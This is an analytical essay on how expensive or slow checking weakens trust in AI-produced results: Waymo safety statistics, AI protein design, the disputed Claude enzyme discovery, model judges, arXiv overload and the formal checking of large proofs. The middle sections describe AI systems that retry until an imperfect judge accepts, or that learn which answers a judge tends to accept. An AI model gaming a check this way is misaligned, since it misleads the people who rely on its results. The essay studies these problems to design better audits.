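If there are no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim a death rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%, even if the true rate is zero.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

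Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered almost exactly the distance in RAND's figure, with more than 270 million miles through June included in its 2026 analysis (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That does not settle whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers. The rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. A car with a death rate 82% lower would still have about a 40% chance of at least one death over that distance, so a much safer car could easily fail the simplest version of the test. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, which makes it a doubtful standard for taxis that mostly drive in cities.

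Injuries are far more common, and the mileage is enough to measure the difference. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If those drivers had four such crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Random variation in a count of 194 is small, so the true reduction would probably lie between about 79% and 85%.

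The fairness of the comparison is therefore a much bigger concern than chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how it matched roads and conditions and on how many human crashes go unreported. The human group presumably also includes drunk and tired drivers, so outperforming that group does not show that the cars are better than careful, experienced drivers.

The reduction in injuries also may not carry over to deaths. A car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. And injury figures leave out mistakes that hurt nobody. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, though Waymo says nobody was hurt.

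### Results that need a laboratory

Biologists can find out whether a new protein binds to its target without waiting years, but they have to make the protein and test it. OpenAI published results from such tests on 24 November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its general-purpose models had designed proteins through reasoning and code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of the five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which summarised a report by Nature.

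This may be a useful success rate, even though almost nine in ten designs failed. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, testing twenty gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and the laboratory can discard the failures. But some targets are much easier than others, so a developer cannot assume the same rate for a new target.

The 11% also does not show that the model is better than people. Showing that would require experts to design proteins for the same five targets, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result does not measure what GPT-6.2 could do alone. To become a medicine, a protein that binds must also work in the body without harming the patient.

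#### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. The claims in this announcement need different kinds of evidence.

The first claim is that the system exists and resembles CRISPR. DNA sequences can support this claim, and other groups can quickly repeat the check by looking for the same genes in the databases and comparing them with known ones.

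What the system does is a separate question. Similar genes often have similar functions, but enzymes can also evolve new functions, so a resemblance only gives researchers a hypothesis. To test it, they have to produce the enzymes and observe what these do to DNA or in living cells. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the function was still unknown as of early October. Nobody could therefore say whether the discovery would be useful for editing genes.

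The third claim, that Claude made the discovery, was disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

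If the Copenhagen team found the system first and Claude found it independently, the two findings would strengthen the case that the system is real, but the claim that Claude found something no person had found would be false. Establishing who was first and whether Claude worked independently would require dated records of the Copenhagen work and a full log of the instructions that people gave the agents, because laboratory work on the enzymes cannot resolve either question. The log would also show how much of the search Claude directed itself.

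## When a slow or costly checker weakens a trusted check

Laboratory experiments, expert reading, and running a proof checker on millions of lines of code all take time and money. This can weaken a claim even when the checker is sound, because a trusted check supports a claim only if somebody runs it on the results in question before other people rely on them. When checking is slow or expensive, people may use a cheaper check, check only some of the results, depend on the claimant for the means of checking, act before the check is finished, or leave the work to others.

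### A cheaper check instead of the trusted one

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems and solves 50 of them. The developer cannot afford to have experts read every answer, so it uses a model judge instead. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 47.5 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in three is right.

Now suppose the system can attempt each problem up to 20 times, stopping when the judge accepts an answer. The judge rejects a wrong answer with probability 0.9, so the chance that it rejects 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It therefore accepts a wrong answer to about 88% of the problems the system cannot solve.

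| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Accepted, one attempt per problem | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| Accepted, up to 20 attempts per problem | 50 | About 835 | 5.7% |

After the retries, the accepted answers are hardly more reliable than unchecked ones. This calculation assumes that each new wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the judge made the same mistake on every answer to a given problem, retrying would change nothing, and the judge would still accept 95 wrong answers. The accepted answers could be less reliable than calculated if the system has learned during training which answers the judge tends to accept.

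In the example, the share of accepted answers that are right falls because the system keeps retrying problems it cannot solve. If every attempt at every problem had a 5% chance of being right, one accepted answer in three would be right however many retries the system had.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this with programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models retry until a program passed a task's ordinary tests, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any system that retries until it passes a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

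The best number of retries depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each accepted right answer does 1 unit of good and each accepted wrong one does *c* units of harm, using the accepted answers does more good than harm only if the share that are right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). In the example, a single attempt per problem meets this condition if *c* is below 0.5, but 20 attempts meet it only if *c* is below about 0.06. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free.

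Developers still have a good reason to retry. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models answered each mathematics problem 10,000 times, and for many problems the answers were rarely right. Choosing the most common answer would miss these rare right answers, so a developer needs a check that can recognise them. A proof checker is ideal because retrying cannot get a wrong proof accepted unless the checker has a bug. But even a tiny chance of error adds up over many attempts. If each wrong proof had a one in a million chance of passing, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent wrong proofs passed.

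A proxy does little harm if experts then read everything it accepts. With one attempt per problem, they would read about 143 answers instead of 1,000 and miss two or three right ones. With 20 attempts, they would read about 885, so the proxy would save them little work.

It also helps to label results that a check has not proven. HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 open problems, accepts some proposed formulas because they match a numerical value to high precision. It describes these formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

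#### Papers that authors have already checked with AI

Mathematicians have started to use AI in a similar way on their own drafts. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September 2026. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, and the probability of getting two or fewer by chance is about 1%.

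Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. If so, the papers did improve, because an author who sees a counterexample can repair the theorem. But the errors that remain are the ones AI tends to miss, so a clean AI report is now weaker evidence that a paper is correct than it was before authors ran these checks. Gehrunger also suggests that a model may find errors harder to spot in AI-written arguments, in which case part of the fall would not reflect better papers. Human referees could help separate the two explanations by reading a random sample of papers from both periods.

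### Checking only some of the results

The number of claims is also growing faster than the number of people who can check them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, even though arXiv's moderators do not referee papers.

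On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting how many papers a person can submit, initially to two a month. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though they might have risen further without the limit.

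Monthly mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, estimates that he could now produce two papers a day on minor problems in his field, including time to read them carefully. The number of qualified referees has not grown to match.

When papers arrive faster than referees can read them, waiting times keep growing. Suppose referees can handle 4,000 papers a month and 6,300 arrive. The backlog grows by 2,300 papers a month and reaches 27,600 after a year, which is almost seven months of work. Eventually authors must stop submitting, journals must reject papers unread, or referees must spend less time on each one.

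If experts can check only some of a system's results, whoever chooses which ones they check can make the system look much better than it is. Suppose 300 of a system's 1,000 results are right and experts have time to check 100. If the experts choose at random, about 30 will pass. If the developer chooses the 100 results it trusts most, perhaps 95 will pass. The developer can then truthfully announce that 95% of the checked results were right, although only about 23% of the other 900 are.

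Leaving out failures has the same effect. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced AI solutions to open problems "a numerator without a denominator", because developers rarely disclose how many problems their systems attempted. OpenAI did disclose this number for its October release. The papers in that release addressed 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, a success rate of about 9% if every paper is right.

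Surveys of published claims cannot fill this gap. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which lists AI-assisted papers that claim to resolve open problems, warns that some may contain errors or repeat earlier work. Such a list also leaves out the problems that AI failed to solve.

### Checking on the claimant's machine

An expert may be willing to check a result but lack the equipment. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the code on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof had over 13.4 million lines and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof compiled and passed a comparator.

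Nothing suggests that Anthropic interfered with the result. But an auditor who works on the claimant's machine has to trust the software already installed there, and a company can choose which auditors get access. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, so the check mattered mainly as evidence of what Anthropic's system could do. This arrangement would be more worrying if the theorem had never been proved before and could be checked only on one company's machine.

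The checks of the Riemann proof depended less on one company, because dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. Sutherland published a digital fingerprint of each compiled file, which lets anyone test whether their own copy is identical. He also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build matched the official ones.

Anthropic's technology was still involved at several stages. Claude helped Alpöge find the proof and had written the checker con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But nanoda and lean4lean, two checkers with separate origins, also accepted the proof, and other people could repeat every run, so the verdict did not depend on Claude's judgement. If it had, that would have been a serious weakness. A field whose only available checker was an AI model from the same company would have no comparable safeguard.

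### Acting before the verdict

A slow check leaves more wrong results in circulation. Suppose AI developers announce 100 results a month and a tenth of them are wrong. If each check takes six months, about 60 wrong results are awaiting a verdict at any time. If it takes a day, there are usually none.

The Riemann announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Maier, who notes that Alpöge called the cynical interpretation of the timing false. Torres quotes Alpöge as saying the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leadership. Whatever the reason, investors had to wait only a day for the Lean communities to certify the proof. If the check had taken two years, people could have traded shares on an unverified result for that whole time.

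Institutions can delay prizes and promotions until a result has been checked. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. Announcements are harder to delay because a competitor may publish first. Keeping a proof private until somebody has checked it, as the Yang–Mills committee did, prevents people from relying on it too early, but also prevents outsiders from helping to check it.

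Some claims can only be checked by acting on them, such as a claim about the death rate of driverless taxis. A company can start with a small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates, which limits the harm if the cars are less safe than expected.

### Leaving the check to others

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) named another problem, found in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose users can pay the network to run programs. At the time, computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and the winner earned a reward. Miners were supposed to check each new block before building on it.

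Checking a block took time and earned nothing, so a miner who checked fell behind in the race for the next reward, while the others could rely on the block without doing the work. Luu and colleagues call this the *verifier's dilemma*. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that skipping the check was also risky. If a miner built on an invalid block and others noticed, they would ignore the new block and the miner would lose the reward.

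The best choice therefore depends on what everyone else does. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) concludes that a network of self-interested miners may agree on a wrong record. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) attributes a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to the dilemma.

Readers of research papers face a similar choice. Suppose a result has a 5% chance of being wrong, each reader who relies on a wrong result loses 100 hours, and a check takes 4 hours and always finds the error. A lone reader should check, because checking saves 5 hours on average, more than the 4 it takes. But if there is a 50% chance that somebody else will check, the reader's own check saves only 2.5 hours on average, less than the time it takes.

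If the readers cannot agree on who should check, each of them may leave it to chance. The situation is stable when the probability that none of the others checks is 4/5, because checking then saves exactly as much time as it costs. With *N* readers, the probability that nobody checks is

(4/5)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

When a check takes 4 hours, the probability that no reader does it is 64% with two readers, 78% with ten and almost 80% with a hundred, so adding readers makes a check less likely. Shortening the check to 2 hours makes it much more likely, as the probability that none of ten readers does it falls from 78% to 36%.

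*Flow* (2019), a design for another blockchain, also warns that adding verifiers does not solve the problem. It requires each verifier to show that they have done the work.

Mathematicians referee other people's papers because they want others to referee theirs. Craven argues that AI breaks this arrangement by producing papers without doing a share of the refereeing. Editors may also avoid asking people who publish mostly AI-written papers to referee, which leaves more work for the remaining experts.

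Famous results are an exception, because checking them is interesting and brings recognition. The Lean and Mathlib communities thanked everyone who had provided resources for the Riemann checks. An obscure lemma is unlikely to attract dozens of volunteers, even if later work depends on it.

### A 62-gigabyte proof checked in minutes

The Riemann proof also shows that checking a huge proof can take little computation. The exported file was about 62 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed, and contained nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other declarations. The table gives Sutherland's running times. A thread is one of the streams of work a computer can run at the same time.

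| Checker | Threads | Running time | Threads × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 64 | 3 minutes 15 seconds | About 3.5 hours |
| nanoda | 80 | 27 minutes 42 seconds | About 37 hours |
| Official Lean kernel, ordinary and protected versions | 1 | No verdict by 22:05 UTC on 20 November | Unknown |

The number of threads matters because a checker running at nanoda's speed on only one thread could need a day and a half, as the last column shows. On 21 November, the communities reported that the official kernel had accepted the export, but Maier still listed that kernel's runs as unfinished the next morning. The two reports may refer to different runs.

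Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, and a full comparison with the intended theorem needed roughly 100. People can rent a computer with that much memory by the hour. Anyone using the export could skip compiling the 17 million lines of source code, the step for which Buzzard had needed Anthropic's machine in the Fermat case.

Users only need to trust the checker and their copy of the formal statement. If the exported file contains a valid proof of the right theorem, it doesn't matter who made the proof, how they made it, or who supplied the file.

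In this case the fastest checker, con-leche, also had a consistency proof, so people did not have to choose between speed and reliability. But Breitner had begun the work that led to it only in July. If the Riemann proof had appeared in the spring, people would have had to rely on slower checkers without such a proof.

### Libraries of a billion lines

De Moura warns that Lean projects may soon become too large for this method. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and Tau Ceti, the AI-written library behind the classification of finite simple groups, has over 3 million. Some people have proposed libraries of a billion lines.

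A billion lines is about 59 times the length of the Riemann proof. If every requirement grew in proportion, the export would be about 3.6 terabytes. Con-leche would take a little over three hours on 64 threads, and nanoda would take about 27 hours on 80. Con-leche would also need about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than most research groups have.

Three hours would be acceptable for a single check of a finished proof, but a library changes constantly. If contributors made 100 changes a day and each required a new three-hour check, the library would need more than twelve such machines running nonstop. People would then be tempted to run only the official kernel on most changes and use the outside checkers only occasionally.

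### Possible remedies

#### Fixing the statements in advance

A developer cannot leave out failures if someone else has published the full list of problems beforehand. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark works this way. Adamczewski and Bloom present it as a response to shortcomings Terence Tao had identified in earlier demonstrations of AI mathematics, including unreported failures, undisclosed costs and unknown amounts of human help.

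Keeping the statements fixed also makes checking safer. The AI agent works in a closed environment without network access, and only its Lean source code leaves that environment, so changing its own copy of the statement has no effect.

The formal statements still have to match the original problems. In an earlier experiment that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Some statements were parts or variants of a problem, and one depended on how to interpret the word "density".

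#### Random audits

When there are too many results to check, an auditor can choose some at random after the developer has submitted them all. Let *b* be the share of results that are wrong and *s* the probability that the check finds the error in a wrong result. An audit of *n* results finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *sb*)^*n*.

The table gives the number of results needed for a 95% chance of finding an error.

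| Share of results that are wrong | If the check finds every error | If it finds half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

As in the earlier example of the 200 listed papers, the size of the collection hardly affects how many papers need auditing. If 5% of OpenAI's 722 papers were wrong, a careful audit of 59 would probably find at least one of the errors. If the audit found none, readers could be fairly confident that most of the papers were right, but not that any particular unaudited paper was.

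Random audits are useful for estimating the quality of a large collection, but they do not work for the steps of a single proof, because one false step can ruin it. If one of the Riemann proof's 1.5 million declarations had been false, checking a random tenth of them would have missed it 90% of the time. A proof checker therefore has to examine everything the theorem depends on.

Many auditors can share the work. If each of *V* auditors checks *m* of *M* results at random, the probability that none of them checks a particular result is (1 − *m*/*M*)^*V*. With 200 auditors who each check 50 of 1,000 results, there is about a 3.5% chance that at least one result goes unchecked. This takes ten times as much work as checking everything once, but it makes the verdict less dependent on any one auditor.

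Auditors also need a reason to do the work. *How to verify computation with a rational network* proposes rewarding people who find errors and penalising false alarms. But if the results are usually right, auditors will rarely earn anything and may stop checking, which makes careless claims profitable again. The organiser can avoid this by planting errors. If one result in ten contains a planted error and a check costs $100, a reward of more than $1,000 for each one found makes checking worthwhile even if there are no other errors.

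#### Incremental checking and public hardware

The incremental checking that de Moura's team is working on would need a record of what has already passed. A change affecting a million lines would then take con-leche about 11 seconds to check at the speed it reached on the Riemann proof. Adding a theorem at the edge of a library affects little else, but changing a basic definition may require rechecking almost everything.

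This method also requires trusting the record, because an error in it could hide an unchecked change. A full check would catch such an error, so the library would still need a very large machine from time to time.

Public funding could make such machines available to auditors with no connection to the claimant. The cost seems modest compared with other research spending. A British research council gave Buzzard £1 million over five years for his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and an audit may need a large machine for only a few days. A public service could also check results too obscure to attract volunteers. But it could not supply the specialists who have to read a formal statement or a written proof, and in much of mathematics they are scarcer than the machines.

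### When the cost of checking does no harm

The high cost of a check does little to weaken trust in it if everyone can rely on the same check and outsiders can repeat it. The Riemann proof met both conditions, so nobody had to choose a sample or use a weaker check.

Delay is harmless as long as people treat the result as unverified in the meantime. Refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took years, but mathematicians could work on other questions or state that a theorem depended on the conjecture. When someone has to act on a result, waiting is worthwhile if the expected loss from a wrong result is greater than the cost of the delay. If a result has a 10% chance of being wrong and acting on an error would cost $1 million, waiting for a check that would find the error is worth up to $100,000.

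Slow or expensive checking becomes dangerous when the only practical check sometimes accepts wrong answers and the system can retry without anyone counting the attempts. It is also dangerous when the claimant chooses which results to submit or controls the only machine that can run the check. Even if a sound checker exists in these cases, outsiders cannot tell from its verdicts how reliable the unchecked results are.
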